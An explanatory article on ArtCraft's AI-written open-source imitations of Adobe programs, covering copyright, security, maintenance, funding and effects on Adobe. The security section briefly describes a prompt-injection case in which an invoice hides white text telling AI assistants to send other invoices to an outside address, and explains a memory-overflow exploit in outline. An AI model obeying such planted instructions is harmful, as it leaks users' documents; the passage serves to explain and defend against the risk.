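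Blanchard has good evidence of how much protected code ended up in the new version, which matters most in copyright. But such a checker can miss copied structure, which courts sometimes protect too. The dispute took place on GitHub and in the press, so it set no legal precedent. ArtCraft is in a stronger legal position than Blanchard because neither Thomas nor Claude had the original code in front of them. But it is harder to show that ArtCraft copied nothing, because nobody outside Adobe can run the same comparison on Photoshop.

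The law applies the same rule whether or not an imitation serves a good cause. If it is lawful to use an AI model to rebuild Photoshop from its behaviour and give the result away, it is also lawful to rebuild an open-source program in the same way and sell it.

### Who owns code that Claude wrote

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this by applying to register a picture and naming his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had claimed that the machine did everything.

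The Copyright Office had taken up that question in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over a model's output to make that person its author, even if the person revises them repeatedly. A person can own the parts they wrote or creatively altered, as well as an original selection and arrangement of material that a model produced. The report does not bind the courts, but the Office decides what to register, and an American author normally has to apply for registration before suing for infringement.

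Thomas's public remarks make such a claim harder. On 3 October he wrote on X that he had "vibe coded replacements to 7 of Adobe's apps" (the post is reproduced by Popular AI), and he later said that he had one-shotted Photoshop. An opponent would quote both remarks to show that Claude was the author. Thomas could answer that he and his colleagues designed the overall structure and corrected a good deal of the code by hand. That might give them a thin copyright in the arrangement of the code, but nobody would own most of the individual lines.

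Thomas also wouldn't own all of the code that people wrote themselves. According to skariko, he made nearly half of the changes to PhotoCraft in its first week but only about one in ten by 18 October, because so many outsiders had joined in. Each outsider owns whatever they wrote without a model's help. That may not be much, since the project keeps a file of instructions for contributors' AI agents.

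PhotoCraft's licence is less vulnerable to all this than one might expect. ArtCraft lets users choose between the MIT licence and the Apache License 2.0, a customary pairing for Rust software. Both let anyone use, change and sell the code, even in a closed product. MIT requires only that people keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache also requires them to mark the files they have changed. It gives them the right to use any patents that contributors hold on their code, but it cannot give them the right to use Adobe's patents.

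These conditions are enforceable because breaking them infringes copyright. A US appeals court confirmed this for open-source licences in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a decision the blog post *Free licenses upheld by US "IP" court* welcomed at the time. Without copyright there is nothing to infringe, so people could take the lines Claude wrote, remove ArtCraft's name and ignore the rest of the licence. They would gain little, since the licence already allows almost everything else.

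A copyleft project would lose far more, because it relies on copyright to make companies share their improvements. ArtCraft chose a licence that doesn't require this. Even Adobe may copy PhotoCraft's code into Photoshop, and ArtCraft could demand no more than attribution.

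## Security, upkeep and money

Pearl began the Gizmodo article by telling readers to be more cautious than he had been about installing a vibe-coded program. The next day, Tom's Hardware reported that commenters were also worried about the programs' safety.

Such warnings can refer to different dangers. Somebody may have hidden malicious code in a download, or in outside code that the program relies on. Or the program may have an accidental flaw that lets a picture or PDF from a stranger take it over. No report of malicious code in ArtCraft's releases had come to light by early December 2026. The danger from crafted files is harder to rule out, because it would remain even if everybody who worked on the programs were trustworthy.

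### Downloads and dependencies

Free software that is in the news attracts counterfeiters. ArtCraft's licence lets anyone change PhotoCraft and pass it on, so a criminal could add a password stealer to the real program and offer it on a convincing website. Because the image editor would still work, the victim would have little reason to suspect it. Downloading through the links on ArtCraft's own site, which lead to its GitHub pages, is safer.

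ArtCraft also publishes SHA-256 checksums for its downloads. Each is a string of 64 characters calculated from every byte of a file, so changing a single byte produces a different string. If the checksum of a downloaded file matches the published one, nobody altered the file on the way. An intruder who took over ArtCraft's GitHub account could still defeat this check by replacing both the file and its checksum.

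A single malicious update to the programs could reach everyone who uses ArtCraft's launcher. But the launcher also delivers security fixes, so people who avoid it have to remember to install those themselves.

Rust programmers share code in packages called crates, and a large program may depend on hundreds of them. In September 2025 the Rust project removed two crates that imitated a popular logging crate. They worked as logging tools but also searched developers' source code for the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. People had downloaded them more than 8,000 times.

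Coding agents add a security risk because models sometimes name packages that do not exist. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Almost 20 per cent of the packages the models named were invented. The rate was about 5 per cent for commercial models, and newer models may do better. An invented name usually causes only an error, which an agent can correct, but an attacker who registers the name first can put malicious code in the package.

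Attackers can also join a project. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a back door in xz, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years earning the trust of the tool's only maintainer. ArtCraft accepted changes from hundreds of strangers in six weeks, so its team cannot know much about most of them.

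### How a crafted picture takes over a program

A picture is data and should not be able to do anything by itself. It becomes dangerous when the program that reads it makes a mistake the attacker has foreseen. One common kind of attack works roughly like this:

1. The file begins with the picture's width and height. The attacker sets both to 65,537 pixels.
2. The program multiplies them to find out how much memory it needs. At one byte per pixel, the answer is 4,295,098,369. But many programs store such results in 32 bits, which can hold nothing above 4,294,967,295. The result starts again from zero, like a car's mileage counter, and comes out as 131,073.
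3. The program reserves 131,073 bytes and starts copying the picture into them. The picture is much larger, so the program keeps writing past the end and replaces whatever was stored next to it.
4. The neighbouring memory may include an address that tells the program which instructions to run next. If the attacker has arranged the file so that a different address lands there, the program runs instructions of the attacker's choosing.

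Those instructions can do whatever the user can do, such as reading documents or installing other software. Modern operating systems have defences that make the last step difficult, so attackers often need to combine several flaws, but the victim only has to open a file.

Adobe's programs have had similar flaws recently. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21349* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in Lightroom, which could write data outside the memory set aside for it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21351* (2026) describes another in After Effects, which could keep using memory after releasing it. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on the computer of someone who opened a malicious file. Both have a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, and neither entry lists any known attacks.

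Creative workers are unusually exposed to this risk because their work involves opening other people's files. A designer can hardly refuse to open a client's PSD, and may also have downloaded its fonts and stock photos from strangers.

### What Rust prevents

In Rust, the attack above would normally fail at step 3. The multiplication can still give the wrong answer in a finished Rust program, but Rust checks each write against the size of the reserved memory and stops the program before it writes past the end. The user loses any unsaved work, but the attacker doesn't gain control of the computer. Rust's compiler also rejects code that uses memory after giving it up, which is what After Effects did.

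This protection covers a large share of serious flaws. In a plan for making its own software safer, Adobe cites industry data that memory errors cause up to 70 per cent of critical flaws in systems written in C and C++. Adobe also calls memory errors the most significant category of security problem in its desktop products. A program written in Rust last month may have an advantage here over one Adobe has maintained for decades.

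Google's experience with Android gives the best measure of that advantage. Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust and other memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to less than 20 per cent in 2025. In November 2025 Google reported that it had found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

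At Google's rate for Rust code, the 3.5 million lines of the seven Adobe imitations would contain 0.7 memory flaws, compared with about 3,500 if they were written in C++. ArtCraft's real number is probably higher, because experienced engineers review Google's Rust code before it goes into Android. But even at a hundred times Google's rate, the imitations would contain about 70 flaws, far fewer than typical C++ code of the same length.

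The one flaw Google found was in CrabbyAVIF, a program for decoding pictures, which is the sort of code PhotoCraft needs. The flaw was in code marked "unsafe", a label that lets Rust programmers bypass some of the compiler's checks, and Google fixed it before release. Programmers often use unsafe code for speed or to communicate with the operating system and the graphics card. Anyone can search ArtCraft's public code for the word "unsafe", so those sections are a good place for an auditor to start.

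Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, which can cause security problems even when the program handles memory correctly. For example, if a PDF editor blacks out a name by drawing a rectangle over it but leaves the text underneath, anyone who receives the document can select and copy the name. A project file might also contain a picture whose file name is chosen to make the program save it outside the project's folder and overwrite something important.

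Attackers could also exploit AI agents that operate the programs. An agent might use PdfCraft to summarise and file a hundred invoices, one of which contains an instruction in tiny white text for AI assistants to send the other invoices to a certain address. People have tricked many agents this way. The attack's success would depend mostly on the agent and on what the user allowed it to do, so a safer programming language would not help.

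Users can limit the damage from all these flaws. ArtCraft offers its Linux programs as Flatpaks, which can run in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to the rest of the computer. The level of protection depends on the permissions each program requests. Browsers put similar limits on web pages, so the browser version of PhotoCraft may be the better choice for opening a suspicious PSD.

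### Security flaws in AI-written code

Studies of code written by AI models have found many security flaws, though mostly in other kinds of software. In July 2025 Veracode, a company that sells tools for checking code, published tests of more than 100 models on 80 short programming tasks. Each task could be completed safely or in a way that introduced a well-known weakness, and the instructions did not mention security. The models introduced the weakness 45 per cent of the time. Code from larger and newer models worked more often but was hardly any safer.

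These results apply only loosely to ArtCraft because the tasks were in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript, and several of the weaknesses concern websites and databases. Veracode also profits from worry about unsafe code, although that does not make its count wrong.

A test published in December 2025 is closer to the way ArtCraft's programs were made. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Songwen Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 200 requests for new functions in real open-source projects. They picked requests that human programmers had originally fulfilled with unsafe code, then checked whether the agents' code worked and whether it was safe. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent produced working code for 61 per cent of the requests, but code that was both working and safe for only 10.5 per cent. About five out of six working solutions therefore had a security flaw. Adding hints about the likely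 flaw to the request did not solve the problem.

The agents' record would look better on ordinary work, because people had failed at every one of these tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 is also much newer than the model in the study and may well write safer code. But the gap between 61 and 10.5 per cent still matters for ArtCraft, because its agents worked towards visible behaviour, such as a menu command that does what Photoshop's does. Normal use will not reveal whether that command can safely handle a file designed to break it.

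Agents can also look for such flaws. In *rust-in-peace*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, Sergei G (2026) shared results from AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities in Rust code. The researcher had run them on popular crates, the Rust parts of the Chromium browser and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. ArtCraft's developers could run similar tools on its code every night, but so could an attacker, because the code is public.

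Another established method is fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program millions of slightly damaged files and records which ones make it crash. It suits ArtCraft well because crashing on a damaged PSD is a fault regardless of how Photoshop would handle the file, so the test needs no correct output for comparison.

By early December 2026, no independent security audit of ArtCraft's programs had come to light, nor had any entry for them in the public databases that list Adobe's flaws. The lack of entries is little reassurance for a program two months old. Lightroom's flaw is public because somebody looked for it, reported it to Adobe and waited for a fix. ArtCraft will probably get its first entries once researchers start checking it.

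### Who looks after the code

ArtCraft needs people or agents to repair its programs for as long as anyone uses them. A new version of macOS can break a program whose code hasn't changed, and a new camera brings a new raw format. For version 0.5.0 of PhotoCraft alone, ArtCraft offered at least 20 packages, including ones for 32-bit Windows, Linux on ARM processors and FreeBSD. A computer can build them all automatically, but if one fails, somebody has to find out why.

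Thomas has relied on users for this from the start. *AI逆向的Adobe全家桶爆火* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Thomas said he made the project public to gather people who would report bugs, test the programs and help develop them. Users soon had many problems to report. One had trouble with a PSD file that contained smart objects, which are pictures embedded in a layer so that they can be resized without losing quality. FilmCraft crashed for people who imported many video clips.

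An agent can do much of the work on a crash report like the one about FilmCraft, especially if the user supplies the clips that caused the crash. The agent fixes the bug and adds a test that imports the same number of clips, which will fail if a later change brings the crash back. A person or a second agent then reviews the fix.

Reviewing is harder when no person wrote the original code. In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of why the code is as it is. He considered a program dead once the programmers who had that understanding left, because newcomers could change it but would slowly ruin its design. ArtCraft's agents don't retain such understanding between sessions, so the reasons for a piece of code are lost unless the agents wrote them down.

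Naur's argument may be weaker now than it was in 1985. An agent can read thousands of lines in minutes, and an untidy design is less of a problem for a programmer that doesn't tire. But an agent reads only the parts of a large program that it selects as relevant. If it misses an existing function for scaling pictures, it will write another, and a later repair to one will leave the fault in the other. Somebody at ArtCraft has to notice such duplicates across 17 programs.

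### Bug bounties and false reports

Thomas has offered bug bounties, which are payments to people who find bugs. Companies use them mainly for security flaws. Adobe also has a bug bounty programme and, according to its *bug bounty* page, bases the reward on how severe a flaw is, what damage it could do and how easily an attacker could use it. It is unclear how much ArtCraft pays or how many bounties it has paid.

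The offer came in the same week that Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its own products through its bounty programme for open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, attributes the pause to a flood of AI submissions. Many of the reports were invalid, and Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, writes that they overwhelmed the reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, recalls that Google had warned in March about reports of imaginary bugs and of real ones that hardly mattered. GitHub had the same trouble and split its programme into a public and a private part in July, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

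An AI model can write a convincing security report in a minute, while a person may need hours to find out that it is wrong. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate by Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. He says that checking a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. It also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate, and that he shut down his bounty programme.

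If one report in 20 is real and each takes two to eight hours to check, a maintainer spends 40 to 160 hours for every real flaw. A hundred reports would occupy ArtCraft's four-person team full-time for one to five weeks. ArtCraft is likely to attract more than its share of reports because its users like AI tools and it has promised them money.

ArtCraft could protect itself by paying only for reports that come with a file that triggers the flaw. An agent can open the file in a sandbox and see within seconds whether the program crashes, so false reports would take almost no effort to reject. This test would miss some flaws, since the PDF with the hidden name causes no crash. But it works better for image editors than for most software, because so many of their flaws depend on a particular file.

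### Where the money comes from

ArtCraft promises that its programs will remain free and need no registration, the German news site ifun.de reported in *ArtCraft: Sieben kostenlose Kreativ-Apps gegen Adobe* (2026). The company earns its income from its older app for AI images and video, where customers buy prepaid credits, called tokens, and spend them on each image or clip. Thomas says these sales will help fund the development of the free programs, according to TechSpot. The company also sells optional subscriptions that include tokens, Harper notes.

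ArtCraft sells access to models made by other companies. *Controllable AI for Artists*, a version of its home page, advertises Seedance 2.5, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Google's image model Nano Banana 2. ArtCraft adds tools for arranging a scene before the model renders it, such as posing characters and placing objects in three dimensions. It has to pay to use the models, and its income is the difference between that cost and what it charges its users.

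ArtCraft would need roughly 11,250 customers to pay for one agent working day and night on each of its 17 programs, if a typical customer spends $20 a month on tokens. This estimate is based on Carlini's 16 agents, which could have worked at most 5,376 hours in their two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or at least about $3.70 an hour. ArtCraft's agents would work 12,240 hours a month, which would cost about $45,000 at that rate. If ArtCraft keeps 20 cents of every dollar that customers spend on tokens, it would have to sell $225,000 worth a month to pay for the agents, before any salaries or bounties.

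The margin and the spending are guesses, and ArtCraft's agents may cost more or less than Carlini's did. But the calculation shows how much the agents' cost and the number of customers needed depend on the number of programs. With only the original seven, the agents would cost less than $19,000 a month and ArtCraft would need about 4,600 customers. Every addition, such as the Office imitations, brings its own file formats and bug reports, and may attract users who have no interest in AI video, since someone who wants a free spreadsheet is unlikely to buy Seedance credits.

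Turning users into customers may be the hardest part. If one user in a hundred buys tokens, ArtCraft would need more than a million regular users to get 11,250 customers. Thomas claims 1.7 million downloads a day, but that doesn't establish that ArtCraft has that many regular users. Many people also came to the programs to escape a company that kept asking them for money, so advertising tokens too insistently would annoy them.

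### Whether the project will last

Thomas has a business reason to keep his promise not to abandon the programs, since they have given his small AI company more publicity than it could have bought. Contributors who use their own agents pay for part of the work. Agents will probably also get cheaper and better, which would make upkeep cheaper just as the programs get large enough to need a lot of it.

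ArtCraft earns its money as a reseller, which is difficult because Google sells access to its image models directly and can undercut resellers at any time. Thomas has also changed direction before. Yang reports that he made a product that read text aloud in imitations of celebrities' voices, and later moved on to tools for AI-made images and video. By November he was talking about rebuilding the basic software of the internet. In October, Tedium called the project quixotic and found it unclear where it would lead. That is still unclear, although ten programs have been added since.

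Contributors may lose interest too. A volunteer who adds a filter while PhotoCraft is getting a lot of attention may not be around to fix it a year later. The number of people still contributing in autumn 2027 will be a better guide to the project's future than the number who contributed in the first six weeks.

If the company failed, its licence would allow others to continue the work. The 3D program Blender outlived the Dutch company that developed it, which closed in 2002. Its users raised €100,000 in seven weeks to buy the code and make it open source. Blender is now funded largely by donations and widely used by professionals. ArtCraft's users would not have to buy the code, but they would need somebody like Ton Roosendaal, Blender's original author, who led the project for more than two decades afterwards. They would also have to choose which of the 17 programs to save. PhotoCraft would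 have the best chance because it has the most users and attention.

People who already had the programs could keep using them offline, but without security fixes, opening strangers' files in them would become increasingly risky. Anyone who relies on the programs now can prepare by keeping original photographs and saving finished work in formats other programs can read, such as PDF, SVG and TIFF.

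## What it means for Adobe and for paid software

Even if ArtCraft fails, it could matter to Adobe, because anyone with enough coding agents could try the same thing again. Thomas and several commentators expect this to make most software free. But Adobe's customers pay for more than code, and Adobe had good free rivals before ArtCraft.

### "Software is over"

Making another copy of a program costs almost nothing, but Photoshop stayed expensive partly because writing a rival cost so much that few companies tried. If agents can write one cheaply, Adobe loses that protection.

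Imitating Adobe's seven programs would cost $700,000, according to the high estimate based on Carlini's compiler. A company could earn that back by charging 70,000 people $10 each. A competitor could then rebuild the same programs and charge $5, and another could give them away to attract customers for something else, as ArtCraft does. Prices would fall until they covered only upkeep. This is the strongest version of Thomas's claim that "software is over", which TechSpot quoted.

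Several journalists have made similar predictions. Rao writes that subscription software may soon disappear, and that other companies' programs may be next. On 1 November the technology site Engadget published Dent's (2026) article *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe*. Harris wondered whether this was the start of "an AI assault on big tech". Downes found it hard to disagree with Thomas, although he reported in the same post that LightCraft could not open his raw files. He was presumably judging where the technology is heading rather than the current program.

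Mathew Duggan, who used to look after the Macs of Chicago design studios, was more sceptical. In *So all software is free as in money now?* (Duggan, 2026), he recalls that when a friend texted him the news, he said aloud that it was the stupidest thing he had ever heard. In his experience, every easy solution to a hard problem in technology has a catch. His title plays on an old distinction among open-source developers, who call software free "as in speech" when people may change and share it, and free "as in beer" when it only costs nothing.

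### The SaaSpocalypse

Investors had begun to doubt the value of software companies long before ArtCraft appeared. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one for legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. On 3 February investors sold shares in companies whose products do similar work. The information company Thomson Reuters lost almost 16 per cent of its value that day, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost almost 20 per cent.

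Bloomberg put the day's losses among software, financial and asset-management companies at about $285 billion. Jeffrey Favuzza, a trader at the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg that his desk called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", from SaaS, short for software as a service. A day later Reuters calculated that the software and services companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had lost about $830 billion since 28 January.

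Companies usually pay for business software by the seat, meaning a fixed price for each employee who uses it. The fear in February was mainly that agents would reduce the number of seats companies need. If an agent does the work of half the employees, the company needs half as many seats, even if nobody has copied the program. Imitations threaten the price of each seat instead. A supplier that sells 100 seats at $50 a month each earns $5,000 a month. If it loses half the seats, it earns $2,500, and if it also has to halve its price, it earns $1,250.

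Adobe's shares had been falling since well before February. In September 2025 they were priced at $350.77, 40 per cent less than a year earlier, according to the Associated Press in *Adobe* (2025). Futurism reported that the analyst Ben Reitzes of Melius Research had lowered his estimate of the shares' value in August, warning that people were realising that "AI is eating software".

*Adobe Tumbles 9% on CFO Exit, Downgrades* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Adobe's shares fell to $198 in June 2026. The company had just beaten analysts' expectations and raised its forecast for the year, but investors evidently cared more about how long it could keep doing well. ArtCraft cannot have caused the fall, because nobody outside ArtCraft had heard of its imitation of Photoshop until the autumn.

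### What customers pay for besides code

Free alternatives to paid software have existed for decades, but people still pay for software. GIMP has been free since 1996, and Adobe's yearly revenue has grown since then from less than $1 billion to more than $23 billion. Microsoft still sells Office although LibreOffice is free. In 2019 IBM paid $34 billion for Red Hat, whose main product is a version of Linux. Red Hat's customers could have had nearly the same code for free, but they wanted a company to test it, fix it for years and provide support.

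Reliability may be worth more to a customer than any feature. Duggan remembers design teams getting nervous before every Adobe update and booing when a keyboard shortcut changed. They paid a great deal for software they knew, but still feared what a new version might do to a job in progress. A studio like that would be reluctant to switch to an alpha that changes every few days.

File exchange matters because most designers do not work alone. Duggan explains that Adobe benefited from selling its programs as a bundle. A customer who needed two programs could often get the whole suite for less than the two cost separately, so almost everyone had every program, and Adobe's file formats became the default. A rival then had to persuade both the designer and everyone who received the designer's files.

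Companies also like to have a supplier they can hold responsible when software fails. ArtCraft's programs come without any warranty under the MIT and Apache licences, so a studio that loses a client because of a corrupted file has no claim against ArtCraft. An ordinary Adobe customer would not get much either, because Adobe's general terms limit its liability to $100 or three months' payments, whichever is more. Legal protection is therefore a weak reason for a freelancer to stay with Adobe. It is a good reason for a large company, which can negotiate better terms, including protection against some copyright claims over pictures made with Adobe's AI models.

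Around 2011 Duggan visited Adobe's headquarters, hoping to find a way to fit a cheaper program into his clients' work. The staff had an answer to every question he could think of, and he left convinced that only a series of catastrophic mistakes could dislodge the company. He thinks Adobe then made those mistakes, beginning with Creative Cloud. His essay suggests that Adobe's position depended on goodwill as well as file formats, and that the company has used up much of that goodwill.

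### What it would take for a studio to leave

In 2025 Adobe raised the US price of its full bundle to $69.99 a month for an individual. Businesses pay more for each person, roughly $100 a month at list price, in return for central control of the licences and better support. A design studio with ten people would therefore pay about

10 × $100 × 12 = $12,000 a year.

If an hour of a designer's work costs the studio $50, the $12,000 saved would cover 240 hours, or 24 hours for each designer. The switch would pay for itself in the first year only if each designer lost less than three working days to it. Spread over 230 working days, 24 hours is about six minutes a day. A studio whose designers lost ten minutes a day to faults in PhotoCraft would be better off paying Adobe.

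The studio's archive would probably be the first obstacle, because it might hold ten years of InDesign and Premiere files, and clients often ask for last year's brochure with a new date. The cheapest solution is to keep one Adobe subscription to open old files, which reduces the yearly saving to $10,800.

Next, a studio that cancels Creative Cloud would lose its large font library and have to license the fonts in its existing designs from somebody else. Duggan worked for a studio owner who guarded the font licences personally and threatened anyone who let an unlicensed font into a campaign. The studio would also have to replace any plug-ins and scripts that depend on Adobe's programs, and print test pages to check the colours. Freelancers would need instructions for using the new programs, but these should be short because ArtCraft's layout is familiar.

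Photographers have a similar problem with their catalogues, the databases in which Lightroom records how they have sorted and edited their pictures. A photographer with more than 170,000 pictures in Lightroom commented on *War on Adobe*, a blog post from spring 2026 that collects criticism of the company. Another reader pointed out that returning to an older version would preserve the raw files but lose all the edits and collections. The photographer thought he could save the most important edits, though not the masks, by exporting them as XMP files. He had nearly moved to Capture One, a competitor, in 2024, but it changed its own licence terms and he stayed with what he knew.

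A studio could, however, drop Adobe for only some of its staff. Suppose three of the ten people are project managers who only combine and comment on PDFs. They could use PdfCraft or another free PDF program, and the studio would save $3,600 a year with little risk. Adobe is more exposed to this kind of partial switch than to a whole studio leaving.

For occasional users, the calculation favors PhotoCraft instead. Adobe's cheapest plan with the full desktop Photoshop has cost new customers about $20 a month, or $240 a year. Someone like Pearl, who needs it for two birthday invitations, would pay $120 for each. PhotoCraft would be the better bargain for him even if it malfunctioned for an entire afternoon.

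### The rivals Adobe already had

Adobe already had plenty of free competition when ArtCraft arrived. In 2025 Canva, an Australian company that sells simple design tools by subscription, combined Affinity's three programs into one and made it free. *War on Adobe* quotes the journalist Jess Weatherbed on two more challenges to Adobe from a single week in 2026. Canva made the full version of Cavalry, an animation program it had bought in February, free. Version 21 of DaVinci Resolve, a video editor used in film and television, added photo-editing tools and could import Lightroom catalogues.

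| Program | Who makes it | Adobe programs it competes with | Price | Runs on Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity | Canva | Photoshop, Illustrator, InDesign | Free, with paid AI features | Not officially |
| Cavalry | Canva | After Effects | Free | Not officially |
| DaVinci Resolve | Blackmagic Design | Premiere, some of After Effects and Lightroom | Free, with a fuller paid version | Yes |
| Photopea | Ivan Kutskir | Photoshop | Free with advertisements | In a browser |
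| GIMP | Volunteers | Photoshop | Free, open source | Yes |
| Krita | Krita Foundation and volunteers | Photoshop, for painting | Free, open source | Yes |
| ArtCraft's seven | ArtCraft and contributors | All seven | Free, open source | Yes |

Months before ArtCraft's release, someone with a Mac or a Windows computer could already, without paying, replace most of what six of the seven Adobe programs do. Only Acrobat had no equivalent from Canva or Blackmagic, but free PDF programs were easy to find. Affinity and Resolve are also mature products with professional users, so most people who would leave Adobe to save money could already have done so.

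ArtCraft mainly adds a familiar layout for all seven programs. A designer who gave up on Affinity after a week because the commands were in unfamiliar places might succeed with PhotoCraft, if it were reliable enough.

ArtCraft also gives Linux users a more complete set of tools. That matters a great deal to them, but they are few. Among them, Adobe can lose only those who keep a second computer or operating system just to run its programs. Tedium's Ernie Smith thinks there may be a fair number of these users, because many demanding users have been moving to Linux.

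The licence is perhaps the most lasting difference, because nobody can withdraw the code that ArtCraft has already published. Canva can start charging for Affinity whenever it likes, as Capture One's change of terms might remind photographers.

### Adobe's revenue and shares

Adobe's latest quarterly results cover the three months to the end of August 2026, just before ArtCraft. Revenue was $6.76 billion, 13 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Subscriptions for creative and marketing professionals brought in $4.65 billion, up 13 per cent. Those for business users and consumers, which include Acrobat, brought in $1.91 billion, up 16 per cent.

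Adobe had therefore kept growing despite years of free rivals and angry customers. Jaron Schneider, a photography journalist whom *War on Adobe* also quotes, argues that Adobe turned its attention to large companies and decided that the individual customers who had made it successful no longer mattered. If so, the people who complain most loudly about Adobe may account for a modest share of its income, which could explain its growth.

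Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of all the subscriptions in force, was $27.5 billion. It had grown by 11.2 per cent in a year, according to StockStory's *Adobe (NASDAQ:ADBE) Beats Q3 CY2026 Sales Expectations* (2026), so it was still growing, though more slowly than revenue. Adobe did not report the number of paying subscribers with these results. It reported a billion monthly users, but many have free accounts.

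On 10 September Adobe forecast revenue of $6.80 billion to $6.85 billion for the quarter that ended in late November. It usually reports that quarter in mid-December, and even then an effect from ArtCraft would be hard to see. Suppose that 100,000 people who paid $70 a month cancelled at the start of October:

100,000 × $70 × 12 = $84 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of recurring revenue.

Adobe would lose $14 million in the last two months of the quarter, much less than the $50 million range of its forecast. Many customers also have annual contracts with a fee for leaving early, so they are more likely to leave when their contracts end. The 2027 figures will therefore be a better test.

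Share prices react faster, and Adobe's moved little. InTickers' *Adobe Inc. (ADBE) Stock Analysis* gives a price of $252.23 in mid-September. On Friday 16 October the shares fell 2.6 per cent to close at $245.20, according to the German article *Adobe abgestraft trotz Rekordzahlen, günstige Einstiegschance?* (2026). They must therefore have closed at about $252 the day before, more than a week after Pearl's article and almost the same price as a month earlier. On 16 November the price was $249.61, according to AktienCheck's *Adobe Aktie*.

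There is no sign that ArtCraft's release caused a rush to sell Adobe's shares. But these figures do not prove that investors ignored it, because good news elsewhere could have hidden a small effect. Investors may also have accounted for cheap AI-written rivals months earlier, when the shares were falling.

Analysts disagreed about Adobe's future. On 5 November, Citi advised clients to sell the shares and estimated their value at $207 each, citing risks to growth in 2027, AktienCheck reports. Six days later, Royal Bank of Canada repeated its view that the shares would do better than the market and estimated their value at $315 each, according to *Adobe (NASDAQ:ADBE) Given Outperform Rating at Royal Bank Of Canada* (Jones, 2026). Citi's worry could include anything from Canva to AI models that make finished pictures, so it doesn't show what Citi thinks of ArtCraft.

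Adobe was also changing its leadership. *Adobe beats third-quarter revenue estimates on AI product demand*, a Reuters report published by KSL, states that the finance chief left in June, the head of the creative business was due to leave in late September, and Anil Chakravarthy would take over as chief executive on 1 December. Adobe announced all three changes before ArtCraft's release. If Adobe now changes its prices or strategy, the new management will be a more obvious reason than Thomas.

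### Adobe's AI assistants

Adobe has responded to AI by selling it. On 18 June 2026 it released test versions of AI assistants for Photoshop, Premiere, Illustrator and InDesign. Users describe a result and the assistant carries out the steps. For example, the assistant can make 50 versions of a design from the rows of a spreadsheet in Illustrator, and rename clips and find the questions in an interview in Premiere. Adobe has also made its tools available inside ChatGPT and Claude, so it now works with the company whose model wrote ArtCraft's programs.

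In June Adobe said that annual recurring revenue from its "AI-first" products had passed $500 million, three times as much as a year earlier. That is about 2 per cent of the company's total. AktienCheck noted on 10 November that any further income would depend on how Adobe prices the AI models in its creative programs.

The assistants could weaken ArtCraft's main attraction, its familiar layout, because someone who types "replace the background" does not need to find a command. But getting used to describing what they want would also make it easier for designers to leave Adobe, because they could do the same in any program with a competent assistant.

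No Adobe executive is known to have discussed ArtCraft. In September Chakravarthy told investors that Adobe was well placed to lead in creative software that uses AI agents. Karen Robinson, a senior vice president, was interviewed for *How Adobe is protecting its creatives from AI theft* (Fear, 2026) and said of a universe in which AI replaces people, "I don't see it". Her remark was about people and doesn't address ArtCraft's aim of replacing Photoshop.

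### Designers and open-source developers

Designers and developers were divided over ArtCraft from the first day. Downes quotes a Tom's Hardware summary that some excited testers saw a legitimate alternative to Adobe, while others dismissed it as "vibecoded AI slop". Slop is a common insult for things people make with AI in bulk and with little care. John (2026) asked in Creative Bloq's *Someone just rebuilt Adobe Creative Cloud with AI* whether ArtCraft was really a good thing.

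Smith compares ArtCraft to Robin Hood because it responds to real complaints about Adobe's prices and its neglect of some users. He believes that even people who otherwise hate AI have reasons to support ArtCraft, though he concedes that the project is in a sense "fighting AI slop with AI slop".

Many illustrators and photographers object to AI because companies trained image models on their work without asking. Some of them are also angry with Adobe for filling its programs with AI. *War on Adobe* includes complaints about constant advertisements for AI tools, which pushed Adobe to add a "Quiet Mode" to Photoshop that hides most of them. ArtCraft is an awkward alternative for people who object to AI on principle, because the company behind it makes its money by selling AI images and video. They would be more comfortable with GIMP or Krita. People who only want to stop paying Adobe have less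 reason to mind that ArtCraft was written with AI.

Judging by the published tests, "slop" is a fairer description of DesignCraft and EffectCraft than of LightCraft.

Smith expects the techniques in ArtCraft's programs to inspire other open-source projects "that actually rely on craft", and he thinks the code may offer a shortcut to developers who want to bring design software to Linux. The licence allows them to reuse the code, so GIMP's developers could take a working PSD reader from PhotoCraft and improve it.

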